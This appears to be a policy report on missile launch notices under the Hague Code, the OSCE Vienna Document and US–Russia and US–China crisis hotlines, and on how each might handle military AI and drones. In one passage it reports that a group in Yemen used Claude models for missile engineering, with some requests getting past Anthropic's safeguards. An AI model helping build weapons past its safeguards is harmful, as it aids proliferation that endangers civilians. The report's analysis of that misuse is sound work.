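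Some of the gaps come from disagreement about what the promise covers. The text sets no minimum range, but Russia and the United States have tacitly agreed not to announce launches of missiles with ranges under 500 km. Such missiles don't threaten the United States when based in Russia, but they can reach Indian cities from Pakistan. Members have also never settled whether to announce tests of missile defence interceptors or of sounding rockets, which carry scientific instruments to the edge of space. In 2019, after Germany circulated a questionnaire about such thresholds, the United States reminded members of an informal 2003 understanding that they would avoid formal clarifications and each follow its own approach.

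That history is discouraging for an AI measure that depends on definitions, because governments that cannot agree on which rockets to announce are unlikely to agree on which rockets count as autonomous.

### Agreements between two states

The 1988 agreement between Washington and Moscow is narrower and stricter than the Code. Each side must give at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, and must name the launch and landing areas. Under the Code, members give a direction instead of a landing area and have no deadline. Knowing the landing area helps a warning crew, because a missile heading for an announced patch of empty ocean is much less alarming than one known only to be flying east.

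Under an agreement signed in 2005, India and Pakistan give each other at least three days' notice of ballistic missile tests, but not of cruise missile tests. Russia and China agreed in 2009 to notify each other of launches and renewed the arrangement in 2020. China has therefore accepted a legal duty to notify one neighbour, which suggests it objects less to notification itself than to the Code or to American pressure to join it.

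The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique argues that bilateral agreements cannot replace the Code because they don't cover every pair of nuclear rivals. The argument is sound, since China has no known agreement of this kind with the United States or India. But the Code doesn't cover those pairs either, because China hasn't joined it.

### The Chinese test of July 2026

On 6 July 2026 a Chinese nuclear submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the South Pacific. China had tested an intercontinental missile over the same ocean in September 2024, its first such test in international waters for more than 40 years. New Zealand said Pacific nations received two hours' notice of the 2026 launch (Hürriyet Daily News, *US leads international concern after China test-fires missile into Pacific*, 2026). An American official complained that China had notified the United States only a few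 hours beforehand and with too little detail, and said the other four P5 states met a considerably higher standard (The Straits Times, *China gave little notice, detail to US before July 6 missile test*).

In Global Times' *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency* (2026), a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson presented the same notices as proof of openness and said the test complied with international law and practice. Russia defended the launch as China's sovereign right. China had told several governments, and no rule binding it toward those governments sets a minimum notice period. Even a member state could have given two hours' notice without breaking the letter of the Code.

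The United States and 40 other governments tried to fill that gap on 11 August, in a statement to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva. They called on all countries to give at least 24 hours' notice of space launches and of intercontinental and submarine-launched missile tests, with the same four details that members of the Code provide. They also asked for clear warnings to pilots and ships, including for the areas where missiles would land. The full text, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, criticises recent tests in the Pacific without naming China.

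China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium. He said that China's earlier notices had been voluntary and that neither that practice nor the Code bound China. All 41 signatories already belonged to the Code, while Russia and India, which also belong, did not sign. The statement's main value may be that 41 governments have publicly endorsed a deadline that the Code lacks, and other states can now hold them to it.

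### Three effects of AI

AI affects the exchange of launch notices because it can help interpret a launch, make hidden missiles easier to find, and help engineers build new missiles.

Launch notices help any warning system, automated or not. When a satellite detects the heat of a rocket, a computer can estimate where it took off and where it is heading, and the crew can compare this with the notices on file. In January 1995, Russian warning officers thought a Norwegian research rocket might be a missile attack. By most accounts, Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. Software that checked every detection against a current list of notices could prevent that failure.

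Using launch notifications in an AI early-warning system could also create a new risk. A government planning an attack might announce a test as cover, and a model trained on years of harmless announced launches might learn to ignore any launch that matched a notice. A safer design would show the match to the officers and leave the alarm on. The officers would still have to check whether the number of rockets and their course fitted the announcement.

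The second effect could make governments more secretive. Maitre (2024), in *The HCoC and New Technologies*, warns that states that rely on hiding their missiles may disclose less about them if AI makes them easier to find. But Maitre argues that the Code allows this secrecy, since members don't have to reveal where they have deployed their missiles.

Giving advance notice of a missile test is harder for submarine launches than for launches on land. If a state announced the exact launch area a day ahead, rival navies would know where to look for one of the submarines it most wants to hide. China may have given short notice in July for this reason, though its government has not said so. The 1988 agreement offers a solution by letting a party name only a quarter of an ocean for a launch at sea. If AI improves submarine detection, governments will probably insist on vague launch areas, and they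 could compensate by giving precise landing areas.

The third effect is on proliferation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group in northern Yemen that used the company's Claude models in place of software engineers on three guided-weapon programmes, including one for a ballistic missile intended to fly more than 2,000 km. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and Anthropic found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon. The company closed the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that it could use without Claude.

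A brief from the Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique concludes that the group is probably linked to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls northern Yemen. It argues that AI helped mainly by shortening the time needed to test a design and produce the next one. If so, AI may do more to help existing missile makers improve faster than to increase their number.

Launch notices cannot address this directly, because an armed group cannot join the Code. The non-proliferation clauses are more relevant. Members promise not to assist missile programmes in countries that may be acquiring weapons of mass destruction in breach of their treaty obligations. Maitre reads members' general duty of vigilance over exports as covering intangible transfers, and a government could extend that reading to AI services. But the drafters had governments in mind, whereas in Yemen a private company supplied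 the help unintentionally and discovered this itself.

The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique points out that states near armed groups that often fire missiles have more reason to announce their own tests, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack.

### What members could add

Some possible extensions come from published proposals. The ones that concern AI itself are inferences from the wording of the Code.

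| Extension | Origin | Agreement needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least 24 hours' notice | Published: the August 2026 statement | None for states that adopt it voluntarily |
| Coverage of gliders that fly mostly off a ballistic path | Published: Maitre | A shared reading, or an amendment |
| Optional protocol on cruise missiles and drones | Published: Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique | States that choose to join |
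| A paragraph on AI in the annual declaration | Inference | None for a state that writes one |
| A remark in the notice that a test vehicle will manoeuvre or steer itself | Inference | None if voluntary |
| A machine-readable format for notices | Inference | Consensus, if it is to be the standard format |

The paragraph on AI would be the easiest to introduce. *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* lets each member decide what its policy outline contains, as long as it is detailed enough to increase confidence. Britain, France and the United States could use their outlines to repeat their 2022 pledge of human control and explain which steps in a launch it covers. Russia, which has made no such pledge, would at least have a regular occasion to explain its policy. However, China could not read the declarations. Publishing them after a delay, as the Fondation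 pour la Recherche Stratégique recommends for declarations in general, would solve this.

A notice about an autonomous delivery system needs more thought. Members already have to announce a ballistic missile test whatever technology guides the missile, so a ballistic missile with AI guidance is covered. Outside observers need to know whether the missile may leave its expected path, how far, and where it should come down, but they don't need to know that a neural network is steering it. A notice covering the possible deviation and expected landing area would be useful without any definition of autonomy, and engineers could also write one for a manoeuvring warhead that contained no AI.

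A machine-readable format would have fixed fields for the type of rocket, the start and end of the launch period, the coordinates of the launch area and the heading, so a warning centre's computers could load each notice without anyone retyping it. The Code's text allows members to establish "procedures regarding the exchange of notifications", so they could adopt the format without amending it. Security would be the difficult part, because an intruder who planted a false notice on the Austrian website could make an attack look like a test. Warning centres would therefore need a way to confirm who had sent each notice.

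A smaller group could also act first. The Code permits members to develop additional bilateral or regional transparency measures, and Maitre suggests that interested countries begin informally with common reporting practices. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique also proposes using the resolution supporting the Code that the UN General Assembly considers every two years. The resolution could encourage guidance on the timing of notices. It needs only a majority, so no single state could block it, but a more ambitious text would win fewer than the 167 votes the resolution received in 2022.

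### An obsolete word, and three kinds of weapon

A much smaller change, adding reusable rockets to the annual declarations, gives some idea of how hard it would be to add AI to the text. In 2002 the drafters asked for these declarations on "expendable" space launchers, meaning rockets that fly once. SpaceX now recovers the first stage of its Falcon 9 and has been developing a fully reusable rocket, Starship. Maitre sees no justification for leaving reusable rockets out and calls the correction minor and technical. The gap is small because "expendable" appears only in the paragraph on declarations, while the paragraph on launch notices covers all space launch vehicles.

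As of 2025, members had not revised the code's text since adopting it. This doesn't necessarily mean they are deadlocked, since states can declare reusable rockets without an amendment, and no state is known to have blocked an amendment. But if members haven't corrected a word that no government has an obvious reason to defend, they are unlikely to agree quickly on a sentence about AI, which several would want to negotiate. They have changed their practices more easily, for example by introducing a standard form for states without missiles.

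Members have not settled whether the code covers hypersonic gliders, which a rocket carries to high speed and which then manoeuvre through the upper atmosphere. Maitre considers a glider covered if it relies on a ballistic booster for a substantial part of its flight, as Russia's Avangard does, but a member could argue that a glider with a mostly non-ballistic path is exempt. Launch notices would be especially useful for gliders because the targets of manoeuvring weapons are the hardest to predict. Experts discussed hypersonic missiles at an event alongside the annual meeting in May 2026.

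Cruise missiles are outside the Code, and including them is difficult because states use them in combat and don't want to publish details of them. American forces reportedly fired 802 Tomahawks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. *Opening HCoC to cruise missiles* (Delory, Maitre and Masson, 2019) proposes classifying missiles by declared purpose, with states announcing in good faith only those intended for weapons of mass destruction. It rejects technical thresholds because almost any cruise missile could in principle carry such a weapon. Classification by declared purpose would also suit AI better than a technical test of autonomy, although it depends on honest declarations.

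Drones are the hardest case. Anthropic also found a Russian team developing a swarm of attack drones with an onboard model that could choose targets without a human, so an AI measure is badly needed, but launch notices are least practical here. The *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that Russia attacked Kyiv and its surroundings with about 600 drones and 90 missiles on one night in May 2026. No army would announce such launches in wartime, and announcing every peacetime drone flight would make the important notices hard to spot. Members could sensibly announce large swarm tests near a border, but the Vienna Document is a more natural place for that because it already has rules on military exercises.

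### The case for keeping the Code narrow

Maitre and Héau, in *The difficulty of integrating cruise missiles in the HCoC*, defend the focus on ballistic missiles because these remain the preferred means of delivering weapons of mass destruction. The narrow scope also helped attract members. Governments could accept a few modest duties on weapons most of them did not own, and Russia and the United States could join without accepting duties on the weapons they used most often in war. If members reopened the text to add AI, any of them could demand something in return. The meetings are already contentious because the EU uses them to condemn Russian attacks on Ukraine.

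Some governments outside the Code make the opposite complaint. Most of them have criticised its limited scope, and several have hinted that they might join if it covered cruise missiles. Brazil, Egypt, Iran and Mexico may suspect that Western states want to restrict poorer countries' missiles without disclosing their own advanced weapons. It is difficult to know how many would join, since a hint does not commit a government to joining. The Fondation pour la Recherche Stratégique suspects that some Middle Eastern governments mainly want to avoid scrutiny of their own missile programmes, and a wider Code would increase that scrutiny.

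VCDNP's *Workshop Highlights the Evolving Role of HCoC for Global Security* (2026) records a discussion of cruise missiles, drones and light aircraft as new challenges for the Code. The EU told the annual meeting in May that members could meet informally between sessions to consider new subjects, but it suggested the link between missiles and space, not AI.

The case for keeping the Code narrow is a strong argument against adding new categories of weapon, but a much weaker one against improving the notices. Notices that specified a landing area, came a minimum period before launch and used a secure digital format would help warning crews, including those that rely on AI, without forcing anyone to define AI or declare a drone. China's participation would also be worth more than a clause on AI that applied only to existing members. *China 'successfully' tests strategic missile from submarine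 over Pacific Ocean* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026) reports that the State Department has asked Beijing for a regular notification arrangement "consistent with commitments made by all other P5 members". However, China could meet that request through an agreement with Washington like the one it has with Moscow, without joining the Code.

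## Military transparency in Europe: the Vienna Document

The Vienna Document already sets rules for how European governments announce military exercises. Those rules could also cover drones, since missile launch notices are a poor way to announce a swarm. The Document is meant to make it harder for any state to mass tanks and soldiers for a surprise attack under the guise of training, so almost all the numbers in it are for troops or crewed heavy weapons. Russia, whose exercises worry its neighbours most, stopped applying the Document in 2022.

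The size of an exercise can be a poor guide to how much alarm it causes. The OSCE says that in 1983 Soviet forces went on higher alert because Moscow thought the NATO exercise Able Archer might be cover for a nuclear strike. Historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were. Able Archer mainly rehearsed command procedures, so Moscow would have learned little about it by counting soldiers in the field.

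### What members must tell and show one another

Under the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, every participating government sends the others a description of its land and air forces each December. The description lists units down to the brigade or regiment, where they are based in peacetime, how many people serve in them, and how many tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery pieces, combat aircraft and helicopters they hold. Governments also exchange their defence plans and budgets.

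Other members can check the list through evaluation visits. A state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it has reported, up to 15 visits. The visitors go to a unit's base, hear a briefing from its commander and see its soldiers and main weapons. The first member to bring a new type of major weapon into service must also demonstrate it to the others within a year.

The host state must give notice of an exercise at least 42 days ahead if it involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 battle tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. For parachute, helicopter and amphibious landings, the threshold is 3,000 troops. The host must also invite observers once an exercise reaches 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. If the troops taking part are not told of an exercise in advance, the host need only give notice when it begins.

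These thresholds date from 1992, when European armies were much larger, as the OSCE noted soon after the 2011 revision. As armies shrank, so did their exercises, until few were large enough to report. The OSCE's *Vienna Document Plus Decision No. 9/12* (2012) partly addresses this by requiring a state that holds no exercise above the thresholds in a given year to announce one smaller exercise, chosen at its own discretion on the basis of "military significance". Graef (2025), in *From crisis to strategy*, calculates from German government reports that the great majority of notices since 2005 have been voluntary or made under this decision.

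A state that suspects a neighbour of holding an unannounced exercise can demand an inspection. Up to four inspectors may arrive 36 hours after the request and spend 48 hours surveying an area from the ground and the air. No state has to accept more than three inspections a year. The host may keep inspectors away from sensitive places and out of military vehicles and aircraft. Inspectors could therefore watch a robot vehicle from outside but would have no right to look inside it.

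If a neighbour's forces do something unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant away from their bases, a worried member can also request an explanation, and the neighbour has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the member can call a meeting with the neighbour within another 48 hours, and then one with all the members. A separate clause covers hazardous incidents, such as an aircraft straying over a border. The state whose forces were involved is supposed to explain the incident through a contact point it has named in advance.

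Governments exchange requests, replies and notices over the secure OSCE Communications Network. They use standard message formats, so a duty officer in one capital can read a notice from another without waiting for an embassy to pass it on.

### Miotto's plan and two earlier ones

Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, separates the software in a weapon from the weapon itself. Governments won't tell rivals where their AI fails, and testers have no dependable way to check it. But if a state starts flying AI-guided drones along a border, its neighbour may care less about how well the navigation works than about why the drones are there. The state can explain why without disclosing any code. Miotto therefore builds on the Vienna Document's chapters about planning, incidents and contacts, and leaves out the observation of exercises as too intrusive. Miotto also leaves out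 warships and nuclear command systems because the Document doesn't cover them.

The plan begins with the exchange on defence planning. Governments would add their military AI spending and research, the weapons that will contain AI, and any changes in doctrine to make use of it. The budget figures would probably be the least useful part, because AI spending is scattered across hundreds of programmes and two honest governments could count it differently. Changes in doctrine are easier to explain than spending and more likely to matter to a neighbour.

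Members can already query one another's plans, and Miotto wants them to discuss the answers at two existing meetings. One is the annual review of how members are applying the Document. The other is the High-Level Military Doctrine Seminar, where chiefs of staff, diplomats and academics discuss how members' forces expect to fight.

At a demonstration, a government might show foreign officers how a new armoured vehicle plans its route and changes course around an obstacle, without revealing the algorithm or the training data. Miotto thinks states may want to do this even in front of adversaries because it advertises their progress, and this seems right. Graef similarly argues that transparency should help to deter as well as reassure in a period of confrontation. But the duty to hold a demonstration applies only to new types of weapon. A twenty-year-old tank that receives self-driving software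 is still the same type, so the duty would miss many important changes. Visitors would also see the vehicle only on a course the host had prepared.

Miotto would apply the existing clause on hazardous incidents to accidents without amending it. If an AI-guided drone strayed into a neighbour's airspace, the contact points could quickly exchange technical and political information. Governments would then discuss the incident at the OSCE and use the Communications Network to record where it happened, the type of weapon and what went wrong. Over time, the network would become a shared archive. Because rivals could read about a state's failures, the archive would probably contain mostly incidents that a neighbour had already noticed. It could still be valuable, because a government that had seen several genuine navigation failures would more readily believe a report of another.

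Miotto doubts that members will amend the Document soon and proposes that they do all of this voluntarily. The OSCE's cyber measures are an encouraging precedent.

Two earlier proposals date from when Russia still took part. Vestner (2021), in *The OSCE's Potential to Reduce Uncertainty*, told the OSCE's security forum it was hard to design confidence-building measures for AI before anyone knew how AI would affect European security. Vestner suggested that members first tell one another which tasks they use AI for and under what conditions, how it fits into their command structures, and how they ensure human control and suitable data. This requires very little of governments and could start with a single briefing.

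*Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence* (Nadibaidze 2022) called for a political declaration committing OSCE members to human control over the use of force. Nadibaidze considered the differences in how states discussed the subject a risk in itself, and saw the OSCE's broad membership as a reason to work there. But any of the 57 member governments could have blocked the text. The paper appeared on 18 January 2022, five weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The declaration would need Russia's consent, whereas willing states could still carry out Vestner's exchange of information among themselves.

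### An exercise with many drones and few soldiers

Suppose a state holds a week-long exercise 60 km from a neighbour's border. It brings 1,200 soldiers, 2,000 small drones, 150 robot vehicles that carry ammunition, and 400 long-range attack drones that each fly once a day. Its software lets a few operators direct hundreds of aircraft.

| What triggers a notice | Threshold | This exercise |
|---|---|---|
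| Troops | 9,000 | 1,200 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | None |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | None; the robots carry neither infantry nor a heavy gun |
| Artillery of 100 mm or more | 250 | None; a drone is not an artillery piece |
| Troops in an airborne or amphibious landing | 3,000 | None |
| Aircraft sorties | No trigger; 200 or more must appear in a notice already due | At least 400 a day |

The state does not have to notify its neighbours of the exercise. It would not have to invite observers either, because the thresholds for observation are at least as high as those for notification. The 2012 decision might apply if the state held no larger exercise that year, but the state could choose to announce a different small exercise.

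The neighbour could still ask for an explanation or an inspection, but it might wait 48 hours for an answer, and inspectors would need at least 36 hours to arrive. Those intervals made sense when an attacker had to move tanks by rail for weeks in view of satellites. A propeller-driven attack drone covers 60 km in about twenty minutes. Drones are also easy to hide. In June 2025 Ukraine launched attack drones at Russian air bases from lorries parked nearby.

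Better wording would help with the notice, though not with the speed of an attack. The simplest repair is to turn the sortie figure into a trigger of its own. A clause might read:

*States will give notice of any exercise in which uncrewed aircraft with a range of more than 50 km will fly 200 or more sorties in a day, however few troops take part.*

This is only an illustration, but it would cover the exercise, which involves at least twice that many sorties a day. The range limit excludes the small quadcopters that infantry units fly all day, because notices about them would make the important ones hard to spot. Like a launch notice, the clause needs no definition of autonomy, because a neighbour has much the same reason to worry about 400 attack drones whether software or people are flying them.

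A state could avoid the clause by splitting the exercise into parts of 190 sorties each. Graef says this already happens with troops. The Document requires notice of a "single activity" under a "single operational command", and only from the state on whose territory it takes place. A large multinational exercise can therefore spread over several countries and stay below the threshold in each, sometimes on purpose. NATO members have done this, as have Russia and Belarus, so neither side could easily object if the other did the same with drones.

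Drafters could add a second rule, modelled on the 2012 decision, requiring each state to announce its most militarily significant drone exercise every year, whatever its size. A government acting in bad faith could pick a harmless one, but its neighbours would still learn something from the choice and could ask about the exercises it had left out.

An alternative would be to require notice of every drone exercise within, say, 100 km of a border, but this would burden states very unequally. Estonia and Latvia have little land farther than that from a border, so they would have to announce nearly every drone exercise, while Russia could move its exercises inland.

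What a notice contains matters as much as what triggers it. The present format covers dates, area, purpose and forces. For drones, the most useful addition would be what they do when they lose contact with their operators. If a neighbour knows that a stray drone will turn back or land after five minutes, its air defence crews have a way to tell a fault from an attack. An attacker could lie in the notice, so the crews could not rely on it for long, but they would know it was false once the first drone kept coming after five minutes.

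### Why counting suits tanks better than software

A tank weighs 40 tonnes or more, takes months to build and needs a base to keep it running. If the annual exchange lists 31 tanks at a base, visitors can check the figure by counting them. The number is also a guide to what an army can do, because one with 3,000 tanks can attempt operations that would be impossible with 300.

AI is as hard to count as the malicious software in the cyber talks, since a government can copy it onto a thousand vehicles overnight and remove it before a visit. Inspectors cannot see from the outside whether a drone chooses its own targets, and a software update may change whether it does. The number of copies is also a poor measure of strength, since a hundred drones that share what they see may be more effective than a thousand that don't. A threshold for "autonomous weapons" would therefore be easy to evade and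 hard to interpret. Governments can still count airframes and flights, as the clause above does, but they would learn only the size of a force and not how it will behave.

Measures based on explanation come closer to describing behaviour, and several need no counting. The doctrine seminar is the most promising. Members have held it every five years since 2001, but Graef points out that the Document only encourages "periodic" seminars and that Austria hosted extra dialogues in 2017 and 2019. Members could therefore hold one on AI every year without amending the Document. A formal seminar does need consensus, however, and some states may not fully take part. According to a headline on the Security and Human Rights Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* page, senior Russian delegates stayed away for the first time in February 2021, a year before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

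Governments could also brief one another on testing and legal review, as the P5 could. A useful briefing would cover whether testers try a system in bad weather and under jamming, and whether a software update leads to a new legal review. Britain already gives the security forum voluntary briefings on its exercises, both above and below the thresholds, according to the UK Government's *The importance of dialogue even during crisis* (2025). It could add a short item on AI to the next briefing without needing anyone's approval.

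States could also use the OSCE's Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security, a separate text from 1994. Members answer a long questionnaire under it each year on democratic control of their armed forces and related practices, according to the OSCE's *Key documents* page. A government could use its answers to explain who is responsible when a commander acts on a machine's recommendation. Other members could then compare this written statement with the next year's.

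Contact points also don't require states to count anything, and the Vienna Document already provides them for hazardous incidents. Each defence ministry could decide for itself which specialists its contact officer should call about an AI system.

### The Document since 2022

Members are supposed to update and reissue the Document at least every five years. They have not reissued it since 2011, missing the deadlines of 2016 and 2021, and another fell due in 2026. Delegations have proposed more than 100 amendments since 2011 but have adopted only four minor ones. The German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) blames Russia for the deadlock. In 2019 Germany and 33 other states submitted a package of reforms, which Russia rejected outright. Moscow said it would not modernise the Document while NATO pursued a policy of containing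 Russia.

The Vienna Document's crisis mechanisms faced their hardest test in February 2022. As Russian forces gathered around Ukraine, the Baltic states asked Belarus to explain the troops on its territory, and Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troops. Russia did not reply within the 48-hour limit and did not attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested. The procedure showed other governments that Russia was unwilling to explain itself, but it is designed to clear up misunderstandings and was poorly suited to stopping a planned attack.

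Russia had suspended its participation that January, citing the pandemic, and withdrew permanently in March. Neither Russia nor Ukraine now takes part in the annual exchange, which would require Ukraine to tell Russia where its units are based. Western governments have ruled out military inspections in Russia and Belarus, and Armenia and Azerbaijan apply the Document only in part. Graef found in March 2025 that no state had used the procedure for unusual activities for three years, although military incidents between Russia and NATO members had continued.

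The OSCE's security forum, where members discuss the Document, took up military AI in 2025. Spain, as chair, proposed a debate on the responsible military use of new technologies. Russia objected that the subject belonged with the UN experts on autonomous weapons in Geneva. The debate went ahead on 26 February, with speakers from a Geneva research centre, Austria's defence academy and Portugal's foreign ministry, according to the OSCE's *1099th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*. The Delegation of Armenia (2025) called the topic highly relevant. In the Russian statement, *Responsible military use of new and emerging technologies*, Zhdanova (2025) thanked the speakers but said the subject had "absolutely no relevance" for the forum.

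Russia had stopped several of the forum's meetings in 2023 and 2024 by refusing to adopt the agenda. This time it complained but let the meeting happen. Its argument about the mandate is weak, because members had already discussed military AI at the forum between 2019 and 2021, including whether the Vienna Document should cover it. In 2025, Britain's ambassador, Holland, described the mandate as broad in *Managing risk-reduction even in times of crisis* and said it had rightly changed over the decades.

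In 2026 the best documented OSCE discussions of AI took place outside the security forum. In February a speaker at the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly (2026), which brings together members of national parliaments, raised automated targeting and the use of data in military decisions. Switzerland, which chairs the OSCE this year, made "anticipating technologies" one of its priorities and raised the subject at the organisation's economic forum in Prague in September. The OSCE (2026) reported that all 57 members had agreed to hold that meeting, where speakers discussed how AI changes security threats. Members evidently find it easier to discuss AI alongside water and energy than alongside military matters. Britain took over the security forum, also in September. The UK Government's *OSCE remains vital to tell truths and hold each other to account* (2026), which announced Britain's priorities in June,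 listed support for Ukraine, holding Russia to account and "responsible security management", but did not mention AI.

### A shell, or a template

The Vienna Document can seem to have little value left, because the states that still apply it in full are mostly allies or on good terms. Germany, for example, learns little about the risk of war by counting Dutch armoured vehicles. If AI were added to the information exchange, the Netherlands would get a good account of German drones, but no state would learn about Russian ones.

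The German Federal Foreign Office reports that OSCE states still carry out many Vienna Document measures, some of them under bilateral arrangements. OSCE staff have continued training on the Document in Central Asia since 2022, and Belarusian officials have taken part. These activities keep trained inspectors in work and a communications network running, both of which would take years to rebuild. States could also use them to try out AI measures with little extra effort. For example, Germany and the Netherlands could test a notice about drones with each other first, since there would be no point in offering it to Russia if they did not both find it useful.

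The case for using the Vienna Document as a template rests on its history, since enemies agreed on its core during the Cold War. In 1980 the talks that preceded the OSCE stalled in Madrid over human rights and security, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland made things worse. Neutral states drafted a compromise, which governments accepted in 1983. It led to a conference in Stockholm that in 1986 produced the measures on which the Vienna Document is based.

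The OSCE cites the Balkans as proof that former enemies can also adopt such rules after a war. In 1996, months after the fighting in Bosnia ended, soldiers from opposing sides began inspecting one another's bases. By November 1997 the sides had eliminated more than 6,500 heavy weapons under an agreement that came out of the Dayton peace accords, and they have since carried out over 830 inspections. A companion agreement on confidence-building within Bosnia drew heavily on the Vienna Document.

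The comparison with Ukraine has limits. NATO had tens of thousands of troops in Bosnia to enforce the peace, and no outside power could supervise Russia in that way. The Balkan agreement also set binding ceilings on weapons that inspectors could count. A ceasefire line in Ukraine would be full of drones, some able to select targets by themselves, and a drone that crossed the line because of a software fault could restart the fighting. The parties would need rules on where drones may fly, notice of drone exercises nearby, and a contact who could answer in minutes. The Vienna Document has a rough model for each of these measures, but not for responding that quickly.

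Graef argues that after the war European states will need measures that work even without intrusive inspections, and that they should start defining now which weapons those measures would cover. The treaty that limited tanks in Europe took less than two years to negotiate, but it followed well over a decade of unsuccessful talks on the same weapons, and diplomats still disagreed over categories when the treaty negotiations began. Drones and their software will be harder to categorize. NATO members could agree on a notice for drone exercises and start using it among themselves, without waiting for a ceasefire or for Russia.

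Miotto also recommends the Document to states outside Europe, and there is some evidence that its approach can be used elsewhere. In 1996 China agreed with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan to exchange military information and announce exercises near their common borders. According to the OSCE's *Responsible use of AI in the military domain* (2024), South Korea, one of the OSCE's Asian partners, helped to organise a meeting in Vienna in November 2024 on that year's Seoul summit on military AI. Asian governments could copy the notices, contact points and doctrine seminars, but they would do better to leave out the 1992 thresholds.

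## Crisis hotlines and rules for incidents

Hotlines are for explanations that have to arrive within minutes, whereas the Vienna Document gives a government 48 hours to explain an unusual troop movement. The term covers links between national leaders, telephone lines between defence ministries, and risk-reduction centres where duty officers exchange written notices around the clock. People sometimes also use it for agreements on how forces should behave when they meet, though these are rules, not communication links.

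The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow connects the two countries' leaders. It began as a pair of teleprinters rather than a telephone, because written text gave leaders an exact record and time to think before they answered. In June 1967, Israeli forces attacked the American ship Liberty in the Mediterranean. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft to help and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why they were flying. This short, true explanation was worth sending because Moscow could see the aircraft and might have misread their purpose.

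Military hotlines connect people who can give orders to their own forces. On 10 May 2025, after four days of fighting in which India and Pakistan used large numbers of drones, Pakistan's director of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart. They agreed that firing would stop less than two hours after the call. Such a call needs a senior officer on each side who is willing to talk, whereas a risk-reduction centre can deliver a message even when neither side wants a conversation.

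### How a notice gets from Washington to Moscow

If the US Navy plans to test a submarine-launched missile, it gives the details to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department. A watch officer there enters them in a fixed format and sends the notice as encrypted text over a dedicated link to the Russian centre in the defence ministry. A duty officer at the Russian centre confirms receipt and passes the notice to the people who watch for missiles. Neither officer has to judge whether the notice is true or ask a minister for permission to read it.

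Shah, writing for the European Leadership Network, says the two centres have never lost contact since they opened, and calls them the gold standard. When New START lapsed, they lost most of their regular traffic, which had averaged four or five notices a day, though Russia had already stopped sending most of its share in 2023. The 1988 agreement on missile launches did not lapse with the treaty, and neither did a 1989 agreement that requires each side to announce one major heavy bomber exercise a year, at least 14 days ahead. The American centre still handles traffic under agreements with other countries. Fewer notices give the officers less practice, which matters because daily use is the best evidence that a link will work in an emergency.

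A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union covers some AI incidents, although its drafters can't have been thinking of autonomous software. The two countries promised to tell each other immediately if their missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if they saw "signs of interference with these systems", whenever this could create a risk of nuclear war. The duty falls on the country that detects the interference, which may well know about it before the country responsible does. Moscow later made agreements on nuclear accidents with France and Britain, but the United States and China have no equivalent.

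### The rules of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships shadowed each other, aimed guns at each other and occasionally collided. Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, signed in May 1972, captains must stay well clear of the other side's ships and may not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at them. Pilots may not perform aerobatics over ships. Each side warns of dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead, and the two navies meet every year to go over what went wrong. By a commonly quoted American count, serious incidents fell from about 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 a year afterwards.

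The agreement did not limit the number of ships or where they could sail, so neither navy gave up anything it valued. Officers who understood ship-handling dealt with complaints in private. But the rules were better at preventing recklessness by individual captains than dangerous maneuvers made under orders. In February 1988, for example, two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right of passage.

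The agreement also dates from a time when nearly every ship and aircraft had a crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea and then struck its propeller. The Americans brought the drone down in the water, and the two defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. A pilot may take more risks around an uncrewed aircraft, and a government may feel less pressure to retaliate for losing one.

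### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have several channels, but no round-the-clock centres like the American and Russian ones.

| Channel | Began | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' telephone link | 1998 | Direct calls between presidents | No publicly known use to stop a military incident |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Regular talks on safety at sea and in the air | China suspended talks in 2022; two meetings in 2026 |
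| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Calls between defence ministries | China declined a call in February 2023 |
| Rules of behaviour for encounters | 2014; air annex 2015 | Safe conduct when ships or aircraft meet | The two militaries review them each year |
| Crisis communication working group | 2020 | Talks on how to handle a crisis | Fourth meeting in November 2026 |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed September 2026 | Prompt warning of serious incidents | Staffing and definitions not public |

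The crisis hotline between the US and China has a poor record. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* says that Beijing suspended it after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* says instead that China suspended a series of military and other dialogues. The second account fits better with what happened six months later, when the line still existed but Beijing chose not to use it. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call his counterpart over the Defense Telephone Link, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that Washington had not created a proper atmosphere for talking.

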